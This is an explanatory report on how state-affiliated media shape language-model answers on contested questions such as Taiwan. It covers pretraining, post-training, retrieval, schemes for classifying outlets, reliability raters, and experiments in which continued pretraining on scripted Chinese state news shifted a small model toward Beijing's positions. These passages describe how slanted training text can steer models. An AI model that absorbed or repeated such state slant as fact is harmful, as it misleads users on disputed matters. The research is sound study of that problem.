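# How language models should weigh state-affiliated media on contested geopolitical questions

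## State-affiliated media and the three ways they reach a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes its own. Every day, people ask assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, about matters on which governments disagree. Some of the text the models learn from and cite comes from state-affiliated media, which are news outlets that a government owns, funds or directs, whether or not their editors are independent.

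"Is Taiwan part of China?" is a typical case. The People's Republic of China (PRC), with its capital in Beijing, claims the island as its territory. The Republic of China (ROC), a separate government with its own elections and army, has run Taiwan since 1949. When Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked the Chinese assistant whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the answer in Chinese was that Taiwan had always been an inseparable part of China. The answer in English ran to 662 words and separated Taiwan's working government from its thin diplomatic recognition. Seconds later the service deleted it and offered to talk about something else. (Li was writing for Deutsche Welle, Germany's foreign broadcaster, which lives on public money and is therefore a state-affiliated outlet too.)

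American models' answers can also change with the language of the prompt. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) measured the probability that a model from the US company NVIDIA would answer yes to the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC". The probability was 0.91 in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 in English.

Someone who asks in only one language has no way to notice this. A newspaper reader can check who published a story and discount it accordingly, but an assistant's answer tends to have the same tone whatever mixture of ministry statements, agency copy and independent reporting it draws on. Anyone who builds or evaluates an assistant needs to know where the text came from and how it reached the answer.

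### Who pays for the news, and why

Xinhua News Agency is a state-controlled outlet, meaning the Chinese government decides its editorial line. The BBC is an independent public broadcaster, an outlet with public money or public ownership whose editors decide what to publish. Article 3 of its Royal Charter requires the BBC to be independent, "particularly as regards editorial and creative decisions". That protection depends on a charter that politicians renew. The UK Government's *Review of the BBC Royal Charter 2025 to 2027 terms of reference* covers measures to uphold the BBC's independence and the funding of its foreign arm, the World Service.

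Most state and public media outlets lack the BBC's editorial independence. In *Independent by Exception*, Dragomir (2026) mapped 588 state and public media entries in 168 jurisdictions and judged 95 of them editorially independent and the rest controlled to varying degrees.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) explain in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that governments pay for news to reach audiences at home and abroad. At home, state-controlled outlets help governments manage what citizens see, and earlier research links exposure to these outlets with less protest. Independent public broadcasters, by contrast, are meant to give citizens a shared set of facts. Abroad, governments want their side heard, and experiments have found that state media can change how foreigners rate a government's legitimacy and competence.

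Free text in many languages is the easiest way to reach a foreign audience. On 14 October 2026 a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office attacked the Taiwanese authorities' account of the Second World War, and within a day the remarks were on at least three free web pages. Xinhua's *Chinese mainland blasts Taiwan authorities' separatist rhetoric regarding history* (2026) carried them in English. Xinhua published a Russian version, *Континентальная часть Китая раскритиковала сепаратистскую риторику администрации Тайваня в отношении истории* (2026), the same day, and China Military, a news site of the Chinese armed forces, reprinted the English text.

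Governments can also place their words in outlets they do not own. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) call news text that a government scripts or selects "state-coordinated media". In China, both commercial newspapers and the Communist Party's own papers print such scripts. The scripts were probably never meant for language models. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority summary of the research, the team wrote that it had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, though it expects them to try.

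### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Text from these outlets can affect an answer by three routes, and the earliest is pretraining. Automated crawlers copy billions of web pages, and dataset builders filter the pages by language and quality and remove duplicates. The model then repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in this text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real continuation more likely. The model thus learns which phrases often occur together. If most of the text about Taiwan in simplified Chinese characters uses Beijing's wording, the model is likely to use that wording when it answers a question written in those characters.

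A model's weights don't record who wrote the text it was trained on. Waight and colleagues describe the effect as laundering, because the government's phrasing survives without its origin. This can lead to slant, a systematic lean in the model's answers towards one government's position.

State-affiliated media make up only 0.2 to 0.6% of the pages in each English-language web crawl that Li and colleagues examined. That is a share of all web pages, including shopping pages. A share of news pages would be more informative, but they did not calculate it. The proportion is far higher in languages with little web text, reaching 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. Publishers also affect the proportion by blocking crawlers. Many began to do so from late 2024, and the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed much less.

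In post-training, which follows the model's initial training, the developer supplies sample answers, has people or other models rate competing answers, and trains the model towards the ones that rate well. This stage largely determines the model's tone, how it handles disputed claims, and which subjects it refuses to discuss.

Laws can influence how developers train their models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, as Ko quotes them, require services for the public to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country". A company under those rules takes a legal risk if its assistant calls Taiwan a country, and it can reduce the risk by training the assistant to refuse or to repeat the official line. Refusing to answer, omitting information or making false statements to satisfy a government's restrictions is censorship. Euronews (2026)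 reported on research in which Chinese models refused to answer questions about Chinese politics, including Taiwan's status, or answered them inaccurately, more often than foreign models did. Developers elsewhere also steer their models, sometimes with no government involved. Waight and colleagues mention the US company xAI, which acknowledged that a software change had pushed its Grok chatbot towards one political topic.

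A developer can control some of what users see without changing the model's weights. A filter seems to have removed DeepSeek's English answer, since the service took it down after the model had written the analysis. Whoever runs a service can also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before it receives the user's question.

Retrieval happens only after the user asks a question. The assistant turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the assistant fetches some of them. The model then writes its answer from the text of those pages, usually with links. A query in Chinese tends to return pages in Chinese. The assistant can't fetch pages from a site that blocks automated visitors, however good its reporting.

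The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, tested nine models on disputes between Japan and China in August 2026. According to 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, their answers to English questions cited Chinese state and party media 690 times and 19 major Japanese news outlets 99 times. Most large Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers, as does NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Eight Japanese government sites, including those of the foreign and defence ministries, block assistants from fetching pages while composing an answer, whereas China's foreign ministry leaves its site open. This difference in access probably explains a good part of the citation gap, though the counts alone cannot prove it. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving models a country's state-affiliated media to read moved their answers towards that country's claims.

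Different parties can intervene at each stage. In the table below, an operator is a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model.

| Stage | Model developer | Operator | Publisher or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Choose, filter and reweight the text | Pick a different model | Open or close a site to crawlers; publish more, in more languages |
| Post-training | Change the sample answers, the ratings and the rules on refusal | Write a system prompt; train further if the weights are public | Regulate the developer (governments only) |
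| Retrieval | Choose the search engine; train the model to weigh what it reads | Block, down-rank or label particular sites | Open or close a site to assistants |

A fix at one stage does not fix the others. Blocking Xinhua's website does not remove the Xinhua sentences that the model learned in pretraining, and the model can still find reprints on sites that the block list misses. A new block list takes effect with the next question, but pretraining is slow and expensive to redo. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts after pretraining without damaging the model.

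### What makes a question contested

A question is contested when governments give incompatible answers to it. Their disagreement doesn't show how strong the evidence is on either side, and one of them may be wrong.

Some contested questions are factual, such as whose missile hit a building or how many people died there, and evidence can in principle settle them. Disputes about legal status are harder because the parties may agree on all the observable facts. Li and colleagues note that, on Crimea, Russian media emphasise control on the ground (*de facto*) and Ukrainian media emphasise the title that international law recognises (*de jure*). Russian state-controlled outlets write that the peninsula "rejoined" Russia, and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. Both verbs refer to the events of 2014, but each implies a legal conclusion. Other disputes are about values, such as whether the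 wishes of a territory's inhabitants should outweigh a state's historical claim, and more reporting can inform these disputes but will not settle them.

Users' questions often mix fact, legal status and values. Who governs Taiwan today is a question of fact, and hardly anyone disputes the answer. Whether the island legally belongs to the PRC is a question of status, and whether it should is a question of values. The word "China" also causes difficulty. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, points out that the ROC's constitution does not use "China" as a name for the PRC, so "Taiwan is part of China" is ambiguous in the ROC's own terms. A bare yes or no answers several of these questions at once, and the user cannot tell which ones.

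State-controlled outlets often mix factual claims with legal claims, forecasts and judgements. Xinhua's October article gives a figure for Chinese casualties between 1931 and 1945, which historians can check. It also refers to "the fact that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory", presenting a legal claim as a fact without attributing it to the spokesperson. The closing warning, that Taiwan's leaders will bring disaster on its people, is part forecast and part judgement. The article is excellent evidence of Beijing's position, but very weak evidence of whether that position is legally correct.

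An assistant's developer or operator can choose among four broad policies towards state-affiliated media. It can exclude some or all of these outlets from what the assistant retrieves and cites. It can label them, so that the assistant uses them but tells the user which government each is affiliated with. It can balance them by presenting rival governments' accounts side by side. Or it can defer to independent reporting wherever it exists, and use government outlets mainly as evidence of what governments claim. A developer can also combine these policies, or apply one to Xinhua and another to the BBC.

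### Model judges and press-freedom indices

Evidence about which policy works comes from tests, and a test with hundreds of questions in several languages produces more answers than a research team can comfortably read. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. They might give the judge two answers to the same question and ask it to pick the one more favourable to a named government, then express its choices over many pairs as a percentage.

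Such percentages need checking against human judgments, and Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants make the same kind of comparisons. Another worry is that a model may favour answers resembling its own, as Ko (2026) warned in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which used Anthropic's Claude as a research assistant and also tested Claude models. The scoring rule matters at least as much, whoever applies it. In Ko's study, an answer on Taiwan passes only if it acknowledges the ROC's sovereignty. That is Taiwan's position, and a careful scorer working from Beijing's would fail many of the answers Ko passes.

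A press-freedom index ranks countries by how freely journalists can work in them. The best known is the World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a campaigning organisation. It scores 180 countries and territories on five indicators: political context, economic context, sociocultural framework, legal framework and safety (GIJN, 2026). It then sorts them into five classes, from "good" to "very serious". The 2026 edition placed more than half the world's countries in the two worst classes (RSF, 2026). Norway came first and Eritrea last, according to UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026), and the United States came 64th.

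Researchers use the index to test whether models describe a government more favourably when answering in the language of a country with less press freedom. Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026) argues that the index needs more local indicators and risks becoming a moral ranking of countries without them. RSF scores countries, so people building an assistant cannot use a country's score to tell whether a particular outlet there is independent. An assistant that treated the rank as a measure of reliability would trust an honest newspaper less because of its government's conduct.

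## Deciding which outlets count as state-affiliated

Each of the four policies needs a list of the outlets it applies to. Few developers would want to treat the BBC and Xinhua alike, so the list also has to record whether the government decides what each outlet publishes.

### Money, governance and editorial control

State Media Monitor, a project of a think tank called the Media and Journalism Research Center, grades state and public media every year. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sets out its tests, which anyone can apply to an outlet that the project has not covered:

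1. Find out who pays. The monitor calls an outlet "predominantly state-funded" if direct state support, such as subsidies or state advertising, makes up at least half of its annual budget.
2. Find out who owns and governs it. The test is whether the government owns a majority, or appoints a majority of the board on political grounds.
3. Find out who decides the coverage. The monitor calls this the hardest part. It looks for editorial rules that bind the managers, and for independent oversight such as an ombudsman or a complaints body.

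The answers put an outlet at one of seven levels, which Dragomir and Jasin (2025), in *Independence Under Siege*, define roughly as follows.

| Level | Mostly state money? | State ownership or political board? | Government decides coverage? | Example (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Xinhua, China |
| Captured Public or State Managed | No | Yes | Yes | Daryo.uz, Uzbekistan |
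| Captured Private | Depends on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes | Turkuvaz Medya, Turkey |
| Independent State Funded and Managed | Yes | Yes | No | TVP, Poland |
| Independent State Funded | Yes | No | No | Teleradio-Moldova |
| Independent State Managed | No | Yes | No | NHK, Japan |
| Independent Public | No | No | No | BBC, United Kingdom |

Only editorial control separates the three controlled levels from the four independent ones. A mainly state-funded broadcaster can therefore count as independent, while a company with no state shareholder can count as captured, as with Turkuvaz, the private publisher of the newspaper *Sabah*. State Media Monitor's *Turkuvaz Medya* bases its rating on connected owners, public advertising and pro-government coverage, and notes that state banks lent $750 million towards an earlier owner's purchase of the business. State Media Monitor's 2025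 edition classed 392 of its 606 outlets as State Controlled and 19 as Independent Public.

The monitor grades news organisations, so it is little help with a foreign ministry's website or a site that hides its backers. The European Union's diplomatic service, the External Action Service, has a scheme that covers both. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, uses this scheme. Official state channels are those that a government runs openly. State-controlled channels, such as RT, are those that the ruling party or state-appointed bodies fund, manage and edit. State-linked channels operate under state oversight without disclosing it. The Strategic Culture Foundation, an online publication that Maristany de las Casas connects to Russia's foreign intelligence service, seems to be one.

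The EU scheme has no class for independent public broadcasters, so it can supplement the monitor's levels but can't replace them. Covert links are also harder to prove than ownership, so researchers usually have to combine several kinds of evidence. A careful list would keep that evidence with each entry so that others can challenge it.

Software also needs web addresses, which a list of companies doesn't supply. Li and colleagues had a language model propose addresses for each company's newspapers and channels, then checked them by hand. The final list had 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. Xinhua's entry includes *Reference News*, a newspaper whose address doesn't indicate who owns it.

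### The BBC and Twitter's labels

The BBC's funding classification depends on how the licence fee is counted. British households must pay the fee to watch live television, and it supplied 65.1% of the group's income in 2025/26, according to State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)*, which treats it as a dedicated fee and not as state support. Someone who counted it as state money because the law makes it compulsory could move the BBC to Independent State Funded, a category that still counts as independent. The Foreign Office's £137 million grant to the World Service was about 2% of total income.

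The government fills five of the 14 seats on the BBC's board through a public appointments process, and the board appoints the director-general. Ministers come closest to influencing content through clause 33 of the BBC's agreement with the government, under which the Foreign Secretary agrees the World Service's objectives and languages. The same clause preserves the BBC's editorial independence.

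In April 2023, Twitter (now X) wrongly labelled NPR, the American public radio network, "state-affiliated media". The label was for outlets whose content a state controlled, and Twitter's published policy had named NPR and the BBC as examples of outlets that did not qualify. Within days Twitter changed the wording to "government-funded media" and gave the BBC the same label. NPR, which said that federal money made up less than 1% of its budget, stopped posting. After the BBC objected, Twitter changed the BBC's label to "publicly funded media", and before the end of the month it had removed such labels from every account, including those of RT and Xinhua. Twitter's own policy contained a workable editorial test that NPR would have passed, but Twitter did not apply it. State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)* rates NPR Independent Public in every year since 2022.

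Grouping captured and controlled outlets with independent public broadcasters can also distort research. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared 122 countries' press-freedom scores with the share of news traffic that went to their state and public media. The correlation was −0.28 for captured and controlled outlets and +0.28 for independent public broadcasters, on a scale from −1 to +1 where zero means no linear relationship. Pooling the two groups gave a correlation of −0.06. Both relationships are modest, but a dataset with a single "state media" label would have hidden them.

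### Yonhap and Anadolu

Ownership and legal guarantees can be a poor guide to a news agency's independence from the state, as South Korea's Yonhap and Turkey's Anadolu show. Public bodies hold about 81% of Yonhap's shares, while Turkey's treasury holds 47.75% of Anadolu's. Both agencies have legal guarantees of independence, and Anadolu's is in the constitution. Someone who knew only these facts might well rate Anadolu the freer of the two.

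State Media Monitor's *Yonhap News* (2026) classifies Yonhap as Independent Public. No shareholder has a majority, and government subscriptions brought in about 13.5% of revenue in 2025. Yonhap can't appoint an editor-in-chief without its journalists' consent, and 426 of the 528 eligible staff voted on the latest appointment in April 2026. The monitor found no evidence that officials gave instructions on individual stories.

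It does attach a "governance qualification" to Yonhap, with good reason. Yonhap's largest shareholder is a public commission that recommends its chief executive and approves its budget. The president formally appoints all seven of the commission's directors and personally chooses two. The Speaker of the National Assembly chooses three more, so politicians pick five of the seven. Even a small share of income can give a government leverage. The government's subscription fell from 27.9 billion won in 2023 to 5 billion in 2024, Yonhap's operating loss grew from 1.3 billion to 10 billion, and the agency had to shrink its network of foreign correspondents.

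Anadolu fails all three tests, according to State Media Monitor's *Anadolu Agency*. The agency holds 50.07% of its own shares, and the treasury has a legal right to the benefits of those shares. Turkey's Constitutional Court said in 2020 that most of Anadolu's income came through the budget of the presidency's Directorate of Communications. The court also struck down the directorate's powers to oversee the agency's activities and staffing. But in April 2026 Anadolu's chief, Serdar Karagöz, said that the agency had to form part of the communication strategy that the directorate sets, which is much better evidence of who decides the coverage than a clause in the constitution.

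### Voice of America and a label that changed

Voice of America (VOA) broadcasts abroad for the United States. Its parent, the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), is a federal agency that Congress funds, so VOA has been state-owned and state-funded throughout. State Media Monitor still rated USAGM independent from 2022 to 2024, because a law requires officials to respect its broadcasters' professional independence. There was some doubt about that independence even then, because USAGM's outlets had to share government-mandated editorials, according to an analysis in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). The analysis still distinguished them from state-controlled media.

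In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency cut to the legal minimum, and the monitor reclassified it as State Controlled that year. Dragomir and Jasin cited the administration's takeover, the frozen funds and the purge of managers as reasons for the change. Those facts concern governance and money, but the monitor's scheme also requires evidence about editorial decisions.

State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), updated in October 2026, relies partly on an NPR report from January 2026, which came out after the monitor had downgraded the agency's federal broadcasters. According to NPR, an executive had urged editors on VOA's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four VOA journalists have since sued, alleging that management made them publish White House talking points nearly word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss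 the case. The downgrade therefore looks better supported today than when the monitor made it. It applies only to VOA and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia are separate non-profit corporations that receive the agency's grants, and the monitor wants them assessed individually.

Because of this one agency's reclassification, Li and colleagues counted 58.3% of the 15.7 million English-language US state-media pages in their dataset as coming from controlled outlets. They used the monitor's 2025 labels; with the 2024 labels, the figure would have been zero. They also applied the new label to Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, and to pages going back to 2013, so a VOA story from 2015 counts as controlled.

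The worldwide trend depends less on which year's labels are used. In English web crawls, controlled outlets' share of all state-media pages rises from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 with the 2025 labels, and from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels. A developer can avoid most of the problem by storing dates with each label and applying the one in force when an article was published.

Labels have also moved toward independence. In 2025 the monitor upgraded NHK from captured to independent, along with Poland's public television. That year it also classed eight of Spain's 15 regional broadcasters as State Controlled, up from one in 2022. A list that nobody has revised for three years will have many outdated labels.

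### The dispute over Al Jazeera

Al Jazeera says that Qatar's government pays part of its costs, which is enough to make it state-affiliated in the broad sense. People disagree about whether the government controls the network.

State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* concludes that Al Jazeera counts as state-affiliated. Company filings the monitor reviewed indicate that the Emir owns the network and that the Council of Ministers appoints its board with his approval. The chairman and the director-general both belong to the ruling family. Outside estimates often put the state's share of funding above 90%, but the network publishes no detailed accounts to check them against. No Qatari law protects its editors from the government. The monitor also finds that the network covers other governments assertively but barely scrutinizes Qatar's rulers.

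*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, excludes the BBC from its list of "state-aligned" media because the BBC has editorial freedom. It includes Al Jazeera because of the outlet's funding, its ties to Qatar's ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom. Qatar's lack of press freedom is weak evidence about a single outlet, as the country's Reporters Without Borders ranking would be. FDD also calls Al Jazeera "propaganda", a judgement about content that ownership and funding can't establish.

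Al Jazeera, however, denies that the government owns or controls it, and it publishes editorial standards. Its reporting, especially in English, has irritated governments across the Middle East and beyond. The monitor cites a 2021 academic study which found that unwritten guidelines kept the Arabic channel in line with the Qatari government's preferences, while the English channel had developed its own guidelines to protect its independence. The label is also useful to other governments. Nieman Lab notes that Qatar's rivals in particular have regarded Al Jazeera as a tool of Qatar's national interests.

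The stronger case is for listing Al Jazeera as state-controlled, since it fails the funding and governance criteria and its editors have no outside protection. But the evidence of editorial control concerns Islam and Qatar, including Qatar's ruling family and foreign policy. Developers therefore have good reason to distrust Al Jazeera on Qatari politics, but much less reason to distrust it on the Taiwan Strait. The decision also affects audits, because assistants cited Al Jazeera more than any other outlet on FDD's list.

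### How reliability raters work, and whether they agree

An outlet's affiliation shows who might be able to give it orders, while its reliability depends on how often its factual reports are right and whether it corrects them when they are wrong. The BBC recently made two errors that count against its reliability. It apologised for a documentary that spliced separate parts of a Trump speech together, and the broadcasting regulator ruled that another, on Gaza, had materially misled viewers. State Media Monitor records both errors but still classifies the BBC as Independent Public, because neither shows that the government directed the coverage.

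NewsGuard, an American company that employs journalists to rate news sites, scores each site out of 100 on nine pass-or-fail criteria. Five criteria concern credibility and are worth 75 points in total. The largest shares are 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. The other four criteria concern transparency, such as disclosing who owns the site and labelling advertisements. NewsGuard warns readers about sites that score below 60.

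NewsGuard also publishes its reasoning. In its assessment of AlJazeera.com, NewsGuard (2024) says the network has more than 70 bureaus and produces a significant amount of original reporting. It cites a report that the US Secretary of State had asked Qatar to tone down the network's rhetoric on the Gaza war, and adds that the request appeared to refer to the Arabic channel.

Critics, mainly American conservatives, accuse NewsGuard of political bias, which the company denies. A more basic problem for contested geopolitics is that NewsGuard gives each site a single score, so a state-controlled agency's accurate football results and its account of Taiwan both count towards it.

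Other raters measure different things. Media Bias/Fact Check's *BBC* (2016), updated in April 2026, rates the BBC "Mostly Factual" and cites the edited speech as a reason for not rating it higher. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Yonhap News Agency* gives Yonhap the same grade. Ad Fontes Media's *BBC Bias and Reliability* gives the BBC a reliability score of 44.63 on a scale that runs to 64. AllSides rates political leaning, and in March 2026 it rated Anadolu "Center". That rating doesn't show that Anadolu is independent, because a government mouthpiece can be neither left nor right by American standards.

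Experts seem to agree broadly on how news sites rank by quality. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into scores for 11,520 sites. This agreement is useful for separating established newspapers from hoax sites. It is less informative about state-controlled outlets such as Xinhua or Anadolu, because raters could disagree about every such outlet and barely change the overall correlation.

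### Wikipedia's verdicts by topic

Wikipedia's editors have come closest to rating state outlets topic by topic. Their list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, summarises past discussions of sources that come up repeatedly. Its main categories are generally reliable, marginally reliable (usable in certain circumstances), generally unreliable, and deprecated (almost never to be used). Editors rate some outlets differently by subject. For example, they trust the *New York Post* more on entertainment than on anything else.

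Editors have treated the main Chinese and Russian outlets quite differently:

- They deprecated RT and CGTN, China's international television network, in 2020.
- They could not agree on one label for Xinhua. They considered it usable for routine facts and for the Chinese government's positions, but almost all of them distrusted it on subjects in which that government has a stake.
- In 2022 they judged the Russian agency TASS unreliable for contentious facts where Russia's government has an interest, and more dependable for quoting what Russian officials had said.

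Wikipedia editors cannot cite a deprecated source for facts but can still cite it for its own opinions, according to the entry for Occupy Democrats, an American partisan site, in Wikipedia's perennial sources list. An assistant following the same rule could quote RT on Moscow's claims without relying on it for facts about events.

The list has weaknesses. It covers only sources that editors have argued about repeatedly, and volunteers decide the outcome, sometimes for several sources at once. According to the entry for 112 Ukraine, a television channel, editors deprecated it in 2019 along with a group of sites associated with Russian disinformation, and later noticed that nobody had discussed it explicitly. The scope of a decision can also be unclear. Editors on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard argued over whether the decision against CGTN also ruled out CCTV, China's state broadcaster.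 FDD cites an Anti-Defamation League investigation that found at least 30 editors acting together to manipulate coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A coordinated group could presumably try to manipulate the source list too.

### Can language models classify outlets themselves?

An assistant would not need a list of state outlets if it could recognise them by itself. In late 2025 FDD gave several models the names of all the outlets in its study and asked which were state-aligned. Claude missed WAFA (the Palestinian Authority's news agency) and Press TV (owned by Iran's government). It also named Prensa Latina, Cuba's state agency, which FDD had not included.

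Failing to identify Press TV as state-affiliated is a clear error. Some of the other misses count as misses only under FDD's definition, which covers outlets linked to Hamas and Hezbollah as well as to governments. The memo gives examples but no error rate, so it doesn't show how often a model gets this wrong.

Reprints are harder still to identify, because a model that checks only the web address will miss them. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's reprint of an RT article. Maristany de las Casas takes this as a sign that assistants struggle to recognise state content once a third party has posted it.

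Models are also mediocre judges of reliability. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news sites. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average but with human experts' ratings at only 0.50. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Developers have replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones that can look up an outlet's owner may well do better.

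For now, a maintained list is the safer basis for classifying outlets. FDD wants AI companies to build their own lists with regional experts involved, while ISD proposes a shared one. Structured public data is a cheaper starting point, but it is incomplete. Carragher found that Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, was usually right when it labeled an outlet state-controlled but missed many outlets that State Media Monitor had identified.

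### Control and reliability together

The table below lists control and reliability separately. The control ratings follow State Media Monitor's approach. The reliability ratings follow Media Bias/Fact Check for the BBC and Yonhap, and Wikipedia's editors for the other outlets. The editors consider Al Jazeera generally reliable, though they trust its English service more than its Arabic one. They consider Anadolu generally unreliable on international politics but have not agreed on its other coverage.

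The top row includes private outlets because an outlet can be free of government control and still be inaccurate. One of them is The Unz Review, an American website. Wikipedia's perennial sources list describes it as deprecated, and editors cite its racist and pseudoscientific content. Voice of America is absent because its reputation predates the takeover and is a poor guide to what it publishes now.

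| | Generally reliable | Depends on the topic or article | Generally unreliable or deprecated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does not decide coverage | BBC, Yonhap | *Newsweek* since 2013, *New York Post* | Occupy Democrats, The Unz Review |
| Government decides coverage | Al Jazeera English, except on Qatar | Xinhua, TASS, Anadolu | RT, CGTN |

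## Finding slant learned from training data

A developer can use a list of outlets to exclude certain websites from a training dataset, but this doesn't remove text that other sites have copied. Waight and colleagues found that most of the Chinese state's wording in one large dataset came from such copies. Their 2026 *Nature* paper contains six studies. Five trace Chinese state-coordinated media from the web into models' answers, and the sixth looks for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

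### Chinese state text in training data

The researchers first compared two collections of news with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One collection held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

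The team counted two documents as a match if the overlap in their five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It accepted partial overlap because web pages carry menus and advertisements as well as articles. To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied the other or both had copied a third. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

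About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents containing particular political keywords, such as leaders' names, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate.

Good Authority reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a dataset than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site, so it leaves out copies on other sites. Waight and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching Wikipedia text the same way they matched state text, and the ratio fell to about 12.

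The team checked the matched documents against Chinese government addresses and a list of 3,383 mainland news sites, and only 12.2% came from either. A developer who blocked all these sites would therefore keep nearly nine in ten of the matched documents. The ten domains with the most matches include Xinhua and the central government's website, along with the sites of a biotech company and a machinery maker, and one for reading novels. UC San Diego, where two of the authors work, says this is because the material recirculates through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. The team probably missed some official sites, so the true share from government and news sites may be somewhat higher than 12.2%.

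Most of those documents share only some passages with a script. Chinese officials and newspapers use a lot of standard phrasing, and a document can match because it repeats that phrasing while discussing something else. The 1.64% is therefore the share of documents that carry the state's wording, and many of them are not propaganda articles.

CulturaX is open to inspection, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of what that data contains. Models memorise a small part of their training text, especially text that recurs, so the researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether its output closely matched the remaining ten.

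The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary web text. The state phrases are strings of party slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses", while the ordinary ones include the disclaimers that Chinese websites print under republished articles. Both kinds are formulaic, so the comparison seems reasonable. The team also estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the result.

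These percentages don't show how much state text the models learned, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised. A model can also complete a slogan without favouring the party in its answers.

### Adding scripted news to a small model

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model with public weights and very little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. Training a large model twice, with and without the text, would have been the ideal test but costs too much. One version of Llama received scripted news, another received unscripted state-controlled news matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and a third received ordinary CulturaX documents that did not match either kind of news.

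The team then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English examples, and asked each one in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a base version that had received no extra Chinese text. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. A version with no added slant would score about 50%.

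Waight and colleagues illustrate the change with the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese. The table paraphrases the answers.

| Text added to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. |
| 64,000 ordinary web documents | Yes. It is a unitary state, and the Communist Party leads its government. |
| 64,000 unscripted state-controlled articles | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government. |
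| 64,000 scripted articles | No. Its socialist system is a form of democracy that fully reflects the people's will. |

The ordinary documents did not change this answer, but across all 144 questions they also made the model more favourable to the government, so some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted articles had the largest effect. Other state-controlled news about similar events had a smaller one, so the scripted articles' wording seems to matter as well as their subject. The 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

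The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model. Llama had little other Chinese text to counteract the scripts, and it received them at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence than it does earlier. The team got a similar result with the later Llama 3.1, but doesn't know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training. Both experiments do show that a modest amount of scripted news can shift a model's answers.

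### Why the language of the prompt matters

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on Chinese text mostly affects how a model continues Chinese text. When Waight and colleagues added scripted news in simplified characters to Llama's training data, its answers also shifted strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese and less in Korean. Of these three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers changed too, but less.

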